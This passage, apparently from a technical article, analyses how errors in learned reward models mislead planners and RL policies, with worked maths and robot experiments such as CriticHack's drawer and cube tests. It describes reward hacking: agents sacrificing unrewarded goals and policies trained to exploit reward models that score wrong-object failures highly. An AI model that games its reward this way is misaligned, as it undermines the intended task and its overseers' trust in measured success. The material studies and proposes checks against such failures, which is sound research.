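Suppose the reward model does not respond to the apple. It returns 0.02 at every step as the agent walks towards the apple, because of small errors alone. A wall in the other direction happens to produce 0.03 because of its shade.

| Plan | No response to the apple | Working reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the apple | 1.27 | 35.7 |
| Turn and face the wall | 1.90 | 1.90 |

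With the first reward model, the agent turns away from an apple in plain view, as in the 2022 incident. With the working model, the reward rises evenly from 0.25 to 1 as the agent approaches the apple (the 35.7 excludes the bonus for eating). Both models have the same small error about the wall, but it only matters when the reward model doesn't respond to the apple.

Even a weak response to the apple can be enough. If the working model's rewards for the approach shrank to 6% of their size, the walk would still earn 2.14 and beat the wall. But the planner compares 128 candidates, and some of the others will have larger errors in their favour. If their average rewards scatter around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest-scoring of the other 127 averages about 0.046 per step and earns about 2.9. To beat it, the response to the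 apple must be about 8% of its proper strength, or about 10% with 10,000 candidates. So if a planner does not approach a visible apple, the response has probably almost vanished, unless something else in the scene scores far too high.

Replanning corrects this only if the errors change. If the 0.03 comes from the colour of the wall, the agent will choose the wall again at the next decision. If it comes from flicker in the imagined images, the agent may choose a different direction next time and end up wandering.

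### When a policy learns from equal scores

A policy that learns by reinforcement changes through the policy gradient. Write R̂(τ) for the predicted return of a rollout τ, and b for the average predicted return under the current policy. The gradient of the average return J is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(\hat R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

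where θ stands for the policy's weights. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the rollout more likely, and the factor before it sets how far they move and whether forwards or backwards. If every rollout has the same predicted return, the first factor is always 0 and the policy stays as it is.

With only two outcomes the formula becomes very simple. Let p be the probability that the policy walks to the apple, and let a single number θ control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then

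$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(\hat R_{\text{apple}} - \hat R_{\text{wall}})$$

At p = 0.5, the working reward model gives a push of about 8.4 towards the apple, while the model that doesn't respond to the apple gives a push of 0.16 towards the wall. If the two returns were exactly equal, there would be no push. If the training also penalises departures from the starting policy, outcomes with equal scores keep their starting proportions.

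Small reward errors affect a policy differently from a planner. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that random reward errors with an average of zero make the gradient estimates of REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, noisier but leave them correct on average. A planner that takes the highest score is more vulnerable, because it favors options whose scores are too high by chance. Even for a policy, though, a reward network's errors do not average out over repeated visits, because the network usually returns the same score for the same image. A policy that trains for long enough on the 0.03 wall will therefore learn to face it.

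The factor p(1 − p) also makes the push small when the policy rarely reaches the apple. If the policy walks there only 1% of the time, even the working reward model gives a push of just 0.33. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* generalises this to many outcomes. The direct push on an outcome is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a wrong reward for a very improbable outcome has little effect on training. A reward gap around the apple therefore makes little difference to a policy that almost never gets there, and repairing the gap will not help much until something brings the policy to the apple. A planner generates new candidates for each decision, so it can benefit from the repair at the next one.

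### Reward variance

For two outcomes, the standard deviation of the predicted return is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the two returns. The push can therefore never exceed half the standard deviation. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for models that write text. For a given prompt, the length of the gradient is at most

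$$K \cdot \sigma^{2/3}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs, and K depends on the network and on the length of the outputs. If σ falls to a thousandth, this ceiling falls to a hundredth. The bound holds however far the average reward is from the best possible one. At the start of each update round it also holds for PPO, a widely used variant of the policy gradient.

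In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many prompts for which the starting model's outputs all scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the outputs for these prompts. Higher learning rates did not solve the problem, but training the model briefly on example answers first did help. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

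Training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning helps when the reward can distinguish good outputs from bad ones but the model fails to produce the good ones. With a reward gap, where the reward does not respond to a task-relevant object, the good outcome may occur often and still earn no more reward than the others. Demonstrations can teach an agent to walk to an apple, but the reinforcement learning that follows has no signal to strengthen that behaviour.

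Low variance can slow learning even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies the minimum training time by at least ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the predicted one. High accuracy does not prevent slow training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 can be in the right order and still give almost no training signal. A reward model that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly can still train a model quickly if it scores one good output far above everything else.

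The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven different rewards. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. Five others learned from its preferences, and the seventh was the true reward with the differences between outputs' scores compressed but their order unchanged. The experiments put all seven on a common scale because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred.

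| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Correctly ranked pairs of the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

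These correlations cover only six rewards, because they leave out the run with the uncompressed true reward. One of the six, the compressed reward, combines perfect accuracy with low variance by design, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. The learned models' advantage was also temporary. In longer runs with these models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy exploited their errors. A second experiment, with four public reward models and several language models, shows more clearly that high variance alone is not enough. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not improve correspondingly.

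Work on tasks with a right answer describes the same effect. In *Prompt replay* (2026), the signal from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The signal is largest when half the attempts succeed, about 4% of that maximum when 1% succeed, and zero when all or none succeed. According to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), most questions in such training are too easy or still too hard, so a small group supplies most of the signal. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from a prompt, proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, this improvement is in the reward used for training, which may differ from the reward people intend.

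An agent with a reward gap can still have high reward variance overall. Suppose a policy has three options, equally likely at first, and the reward model responds strongly to hazards but not to apples. The push on each option is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

| Option | Predicted return | Push at the start | Push once the policy avoids the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
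| Walk to the apple | 1.27 | +7.1 | −0.16 |
| Face the wall | 1.90 | +7.3 | +0.16 |
| Stay next to the hazard | −63.4 | −14.4 | 0 |

Learning is fast at first, and the predicted return climbs steeply, but all of that progress comes from learning to avoid the hazard. After that, the rewards only push the agent weakly towards the wall, and a developer who looks only at the learning curve will see a healthy run that has levelled off. Rescaling the rewards to increase their variance would make the problem worse, because it would enlarge the wall's accidental advantage. To find the missing signal, the developer would have to measure the variance among outcomes that differ only in whether the agent reaches the apple.

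Planners are less sensitive to low reward variance than policy training is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for a procedure that generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If a reward model gives the apple a tiny but reliable advantage over everything else, a planner will go to the apple at once, but a policy trained on that reward may take very long to learn to do so.

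### Ignored goals and sacrificed goals

An agent that gets no reward for a goal may simply not pursue it, as with the apple. A more serious problem arises when the agent makes an unrewarded goal worse to gain more of something rewarded. A robot that gets no signal for a glass may leave it standing, or may knock it off the table because it is in the shortest path to the cup.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when the second outcome is unavoidable. Their argument has four premises:

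1. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
2. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. Every attribute uses up some of the available room, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
3. The agent's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and more of each of these always raises it.
4. The agent optimises this objective as far as the constraint allows.

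If the process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute in its objective, so the process would not yet have converged.

For example, let the true value be √a + √b, with a + b = 10 and neither below zero. The best division is 5 and 5, which gives 4.47. An agent whose objective includes a but not b will end at a = 10 and b = 0, which gives 3.16. If it starts at a = 2 and b = 8, the true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47, returns to 4.24 when a reaches 8, and then keeps falling. Someone who checks the agent early would see the true value rising.

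The loss in this example is limited because b cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can grow without limit under two further conditions. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to the value and the constraint, the benefit of increasing each one shrinks toward zero relative to the room it takes up, and the room needed for each further unit never gets close to zero.

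For robots, the premise that fails most often is the second. Suppose a and b have separate limits of 5 each. Lowering b no longer makes room for a, so an agent rewarded only for a gains nothing by lowering b. It will raise a to 5 and might leave b at 3, which gives a true value of 3.97. But it also gains nothing by protecting b, which could end anywhere between 0 and 5 as a side effect. In the original model, the true value can also rise if something prevents the agent from changing the missing attributes. With b held at 5, raising a from 2 to 5 increases the true value from 3.65 to 4.47, even though b is still missing from the objective.

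The other premises can fail too. A planner that compares 128 random candidates does not optimise completely, and in the first example an agent that stopped halfway would have done no harm. An agent may also have reasons other than the learned reward to serve the missing attribute, such as habits from earlier training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this in a preprint that applies a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees with several tasks. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort and behaves as if it gave weight

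$$\lambda r + (1 - \lambda) w$$

to an aspect of quality that the evaluation measures, and (1 − λ)w to one that it doesn't. Here w is the aspect's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. With λ = 0.5 and all other weights at 1, the agent in the example chooses a = 8 and b = 2, for a true value of 4.24. Having half of its motivation from elsewhere preserves most of the value. A robot that learns from scratch on a learned reward alone is close to λ = 1.

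Wang and Huang call the resulting neglect inevitable, but their proof assumes that the budget is fixed and that effort on one aspect adds nothing to another. In the apple arena, the budget is the 900 steps of an episode. The agent can't use steps in front of the wall to walk to the apple, so it gets fewer apples when the wall is falsely rewarded. The second assumption is less safe there, because a single walk can serve two purposes.

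### When the agent reaches an unrewarded goal anyway

An agent eats an apple just by coming close to it, so it can eat one by accident. The random agent in the apple experiment ate about one apple in three. Rahtz and colleagues had chosen the lengths of its turns and forward runs that led to the most apples eaten. A planner whose scores contain only random errors behaves somewhat similarly. If 5 of its 128 candidates lead to an apple, it picks one of them about 4% of the time. Over the 18 decisions of an episode, it has about a 50% chance of picking one at least once, assuming that the errors are independent and apples stay equally easy to reach.

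The apple may also lie on the way to something that does earn reward. If the wall with the 0.03 reward is behind the apple, the agent will walk through the apple to reach the wall and will appear to be seeking the apple. Moving the apple two metres to the side would end this apparent success.

Training can produce a similar effect without a shared path. According to the analysis in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, when training makes one outcome more or less likely, it also shifts outcomes with similar features in the same direction. If a policy earns reward for walking to red apples and its network represents red and green apples similarly, it may walk to green apples too, even though the reward model gives no signal for them.

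Policies that learn from recordings can succeed with a reward that contains no information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets of recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, the resulting policies often did much better than both the policy that made the recordings and one that imitated them. They sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward. The results were similar across several algorithms and dozens of datasets.

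These algorithms are pessimistic about situations missing from the recordings, so the policy learns to stay where it has data. The recordings are also often selective. In a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, for example, recordings that touched the lava stopped early, and the longest ones ended at the key. A policy that stays within the recordings for as long as possible therefore goes to the key, whatever the reward.

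Li and colleagues propose training the same algorithm on the same recordings with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. Only improvement over this control is evidence that the reward helped. Their result may not carry over to planners or to agents that explore for themselves, but it does apply to robots that learn from stored recordings with a learned reward, as those of Cabi and colleagues did. If most of the stored attempts at fetching a cup end with the cup in the gripper, a policy may learn to fetch it even if the reward model doesn't respond to cups.

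Rare failures to respond are also hard to detect from an average success rate. Suppose an agent eats a visible apple 90% of the time when the reward model responds to the apple, and 33% of the time, by chance, when the model doesn't. If the model fails to respond in 1% of scenes, the overall rate is 89.4%, compared with 90% for a model that always responds. A developer would need more than 20,000 scenes for each model to make that difference twice as large as its standard error.

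An agent's neglect of a goal is equally weak evidence that the reward signal for that goal is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward is correct for the real goal but wrongly includes a small reward, a twentieth of the goal's, for being at an intermediate step. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but the agent then needs 1,000 steps to get back to it, pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate step gives 5. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay there and never reach the goal. In the apple arena, a small reward for standing on the button could similarly lead the agent to ignore the open gate, even though the reward model responds correctly to the apple behind it.

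## Robot reward models that recognise the action but not the object

A robot told to open the middle drawer may open the upper one instead. In both cases the camera shows a gripper pulling out a drawer, so a reward model that recognises the action but not the object will score the two attempts about equally. Luo and colleagues call the robot's mistake a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name and so fails the task. A reward model that scores such a failure highly has both a reward gap and a false positive, as with the wrong apple earlier.

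Most general-purpose robot reward models in 2026 are vision-language models (networks that take in images and text) further trained to judge a video of a robot against a written instruction. A single model can therefore score many tasks, but it must identify from the instruction which object matters.

### Training data with few failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training set and a benchmark for robot reward models. It also introduces two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, which score a video of a complete attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the videos in the dataset come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot. People made these recordings to teach policies by example, so the robot nearly always succeeds, and Lee and colleagues give every one of them a 5. A model trained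 only on these recordings could reach zero error by always giving a 5, without using the video or the instruction.

Recording failures on real robots takes time, so Lee and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instructions:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, describes the video in detail, especially its final frame.
2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
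3. A smaller language model writes each instruction as a short command.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores are inconsistent.

Lee and colleagues paired robot videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove counts as a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos off before the task was finished, and added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score real attempts by robot policies, including many natural failures.

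Training on artificial failures made the 4B model's scores much more accurate. Its average error was 0.845 points with all the training data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases. The model therefore learned little about failures elsewhere from natural failures on a single type of robot, although the full training set was also larger.

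According to a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it connects the instruction to the scene. The relabelling method's negative examples cover some kinds of failed ending better than others. For scores of 3 and 4, the new instruction must keep the original target object, and the prompt forbids replacing a cabinet with its upper door. For a score of 1, the prompt's example is a robot that handled a completely different object. The prompt does not call for an instruction that names the drawer next to the one the robot opened, though such an instruction could still come up at a score of 1 or 2.

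The benchmark has 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, and a person checked every score. Among 22 models, RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error (0.665), just ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691) and well ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.906), which Google trained for robotics. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The results were also uneven, with RoboReward 8B off by an average of 1.39 points on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

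Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train policies on a real arm, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Negatives from other tasks

*Robometer* reports that when RoboReward 4B, the smaller RoboReward model, supplied the reward for training a real robot arm, it frequently gave the top score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. The score also determined when an attempt ended, so these attempts stopped early and training reinforced the mistake. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward 4B, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward.

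Robometer is a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including many failures. For each frame, it predicts how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. To make these predictions depend on the instruction, its developers pair two videos with different instructions, give the model only one of the instructions, and set the target progress to 0 for the video that doesn't match it.

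Robometer's training teaches it that doing the wrong task well earns no reward. But the two videos used for this can come from anywhere in the dataset, so they will often differ in the room, the robot and the action. The model can tell them apart without checking which of two drawers the robot pulled. In tests on new recordings from three research institutions, Robometer matched videos to instructions better than its competitors did. That is good evidence that it recognises tasks, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish two identical objects side by side. The paper warns that rare, subtle or task-specific failures may be missing from the training data.

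### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

In the preprint *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues ran a test with two identical objects, the upper and middle drawers of a cabinet. A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer when the upper one is already partly open. The attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The experimenters read these distances directly from the simulator, so the measurements do not depend on any reward model.

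The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows the change in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

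| Reward used for training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 points in the last row are well within the margin of error, so training on the completion signal raised only the success rate. A developer who tracked only that rate would have judged all four rewards effective.

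There are few runs, but the pattern is consistent. Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and the completion signal. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in each of the eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in each of the eight control runs.

Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate collection of drawer attempts, this happened in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

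Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second initial policy and a different cabinet layout, and compared each test attempt before and after training on Robometer. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and another 189 such attempts became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and only 50 wrong-object failures became successes. This initial policy had already had some training on both learned rewards, so the first experiment is the cleaner test.

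### How a good average hides the confusion

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the first initial policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of .850. When the comparison included only wrong-object failures, its AUROC was .539, barely better than guessing.

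The two values are compatible because the overall AUROC is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for all other failures. Then

$$A_{S,\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{S,N}$$

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of these were wrong-object failures, so λ = 0.17. In most of the other 352, the robot made little progress, and Robometer told them apart from successes easily, with an AUROC of .914. The average is 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

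Luo and colleagues collected attempts before, during and after training the second initial policy. Across all these attempts, Robometer had an overall AUROC of .813, but it tended to score wrong-object failures higher than successes (an AUROC of .372).

Rescoring 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions tested whether Robometer was using the instruction. This is in effect the swap test described earlier.

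| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| Open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
| Pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

With the cup instruction, both scores drop almost to zero, so the model's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction names the top drawer, the attempts that opened the middle one still score higher, and by a wider margin. The swap measure is (.679 − .619) − (.747 − .602) = −.085, when it should be clearly positive. RoboReward 8B also gave higher scores to opening the middle drawer when the instruction named the top one.

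### When an outcome becomes more frequent

Training on Robometer produced more wrong-object failures because it scored them higher than most of the initial policy's attempts. On average, they scored slightly below successes.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy π₀. The policy π then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

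where r is the reward for a whole attempt, and the KL divergence measures how much the new policy's attempts differ statistically from the old one's. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. The best solution is known exactly and is called an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Every possible attempt τ keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. To find the new share of an outcome c, such as wrong-object failures, average this factor over the attempts with that outcome and divide by its average over all attempts:

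$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

If β is large, the factor is approximately 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right)$$

So an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts, even if it is no higher than the average reward for success. The same condition applies to the policy-gradient push in the previous section.

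On the first initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of .64, wrong-object failures .61, and all attempts .32. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the overall average, so both should become more common. As a rough calculation, if every attempt scores the average for its kind (about .18 for the other failures) and β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-object failures start to decline only after reaching 37% of attempts, when the other failures are down to about 4%.

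RoboReward 8B gave both outcomes 0.95 and all attempts 0.79, so the same argument applies. The completion signal scores an attempt by how far the middle drawer opened, so opening the upper drawer does not raise the score.

Luo and colleagues treat the tilt as a first approximation because it only reweights what the initial policy already does, while training a whole network can also create new behaviour. They chose β so that the tilted policy gained as much reward as the trained policies did. For Robometer, the tilt predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 over the eight runs. It was much less accurate for a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on simulator labels, where it predicted 27.7 points more success and the policies gained 15.5.

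The tilt worked better in a simpler set-up, where training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy network. Across 26 comparisons, each covering one training run or one test condition within a run, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89. These failures rose clearly in 11 of the 20 training runs.

The simpler set-up also produced the more familiar kind of over-optimisation, in which success falls. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Training had concentrated on the noise sequences with the highest scores, and those sequences produced wrong-object attempts.

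### Predictions for a stacking task

Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second simulated task before training any policy on it, which is a more convincing test of their explanation than fitting results they already had. In this task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube that is either blue or nearly the same red.

The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position and hardly by its colour. If it learns to prefer the decoy's position, it stacks the decoy more often and the target less often. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target rather than with every other attempt, so the comparison with all attempts does not work here. More generally, an outcome becomes more common relative to the attempts it competes with if its average reward is higher than theirs, because the tilt has the same form within any group of attempts.

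Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase. If the two cubes are swapped, the same preference favours the target. When training used both decoy colours, Robometer scored the blue cube low enough that the target's position had the advantage overall.

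| Placement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. In the two placements without an increase, training on Robometer raised the success rate to 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's own success signal eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three placements.

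The swapped placement also shows that the rule's prediction depends on knowing which behaviours compete with each other. Stacks of the near-red decoy from the first position scored about .52, well above the average of .34 for all attempts, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues avoided this mistake by studying how their initial policy chose between the cubes. A developer who knows less about the policy could pick the wrong comparison.

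### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues built a physical copy of the drawer scene and ran the trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each condition had 120 trials, which for the trained policies meant 40 trials for each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
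| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The comparison of wrong-object rates in the last two rows was planned before the first trial. The difference is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The trials show that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real arm. They do not test training on real video, although Robometer also confused the drawers on real video. In the initial policy's trials, its average score was .59 for wrong-object failures, .34 for successes and .10 for all trials.

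### A check before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so a developer can apply it before spending anything on training:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

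The check took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by watching the videos, while a single training run took 5,040. It was correct in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues examined, including seven where it was done before training. The nine cases are not independent, because they cover two tasks and mostly use the same reward model.

The check also depends on someone identifying and labelling each kind of failure. The AUROC and the success rate did not reveal wrong-object failures because both metrics grouped them with other failures, and the check would likewise miss any kind of failure without its own label.

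When the check predicts a problem, training more gently does not solve it. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint and kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under "open the middle drawer" makes the problem worse, because Robometer does not match the words to the correct drawer and the difference ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

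### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that uses the re-rendering described earlier. They re-render each attempt with every object the instruction did not name in its starting position, then train on the score Robometer gives the new frames. An attempt therefore no longer gets credit for visibly moving the wrong object. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed.

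On the initial policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from .61 to .19 and left the average for successes almost unchanged at .61. The new overall average was .27, above the score for wrong-object failures, so the check predicted that these failures would not increase. In three training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the completion signal. Wrong-object stacks fell to zero in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer score.

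Two control experiments support this explanation. Rendering the final scene a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from putting the objects back. A simpler rule, which set the reward to zero if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule gave almost all of them zero reward.

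The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore a past state and move single objects. It can't be used when training directly on a physical robot, because a camera recording cannot be rendered again with one drawer closed. The developer also has to know which objects the instruction refers to, which is easy for "the middle drawer" and harder for "tidy up the table".

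The repair also hides damage from the reward model. If the robot knocks a glass over on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the glass standing where it was, so the reward model cannot penalise the fall. This did no measurable harm in the drawer experiment, where the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer (including successful attempts) rose about as much as it did with the completion signal. In a scene with fragile objects, the developer would need a separate penalty for disturbing them.

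Luo and colleagues also suggest fixing the reward model itself by training it on examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, but they did not test this.

### Whether held-out accuracy predicts the result of training

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary accuracy tests, concluding that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to how useful a reward model will be. They took a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's average error on held-out attempts, and trained policies on its scores in three simulated tasks. Versions with lower error tended to produce policies with higher final success rates (r = 0.83).

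The range of models that Lee and colleagues compared may explain why their result seems to conflict with CriticHack and with the apple experiment, where held-out loss was a poor guide. They compared versions of one model, from untrained for the task to fully trained. A version that cannot tell a useless attempt from a good one will score badly on both measures, and differences that large can produce a high correlation. Luo and colleagues studied finished models that already made this distinction well, and asked what those models still confused.

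The two teams also measured different results. Lee and colleagues recorded how often the policy succeeded. In the drawer experiment, success rose under every learned reward, as expected with a reasonably accurate reward model, but so did wrong-object failures. A correlation with success can be high whether or not wrong-object failures rise. The confusion also somewhat limited the gains in success. Policies trained on RoboReward 8B, the most accurate model in its own benchmark, gained 8.6 points less than those trained on the completion signal.

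An average error can stay low even when a model misjudges every instance of a rare failure. Suppose wrong-object failures make up 0.65% of a benchmark and a model gives each of them 5 points instead of 1. In an unweighted average over attempts, this adds 0.65% × 4 = 0.026 to the error, which equals the gap between RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini. By comparison, Luo and colleagues' initial policy produced wrong-object failures in 14% of its attempts.

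Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but it cannot show that a high-scoring model responds to the right object. Neither finding has been tested widely. The correlation comes from three simulated tasks and related versions of one model. CriticHack covers two tasks, with one to eight full training runs per reward, and its drawer scene includes an obvious distractor, a drawer that is already partly open.

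How much any remaining confusion between objects matters also depends on how the scores are used. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including pairs that differ in whether the robot met a condition such as the right destination. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them. But scores given during an attempt tracked the robot's progress through its movements more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. A policy trained on such scores can earn reward for making the movements that open a drawer, even if it is the wrong drawer.

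## Telling a reward gap from a dynamics, planning or policy error

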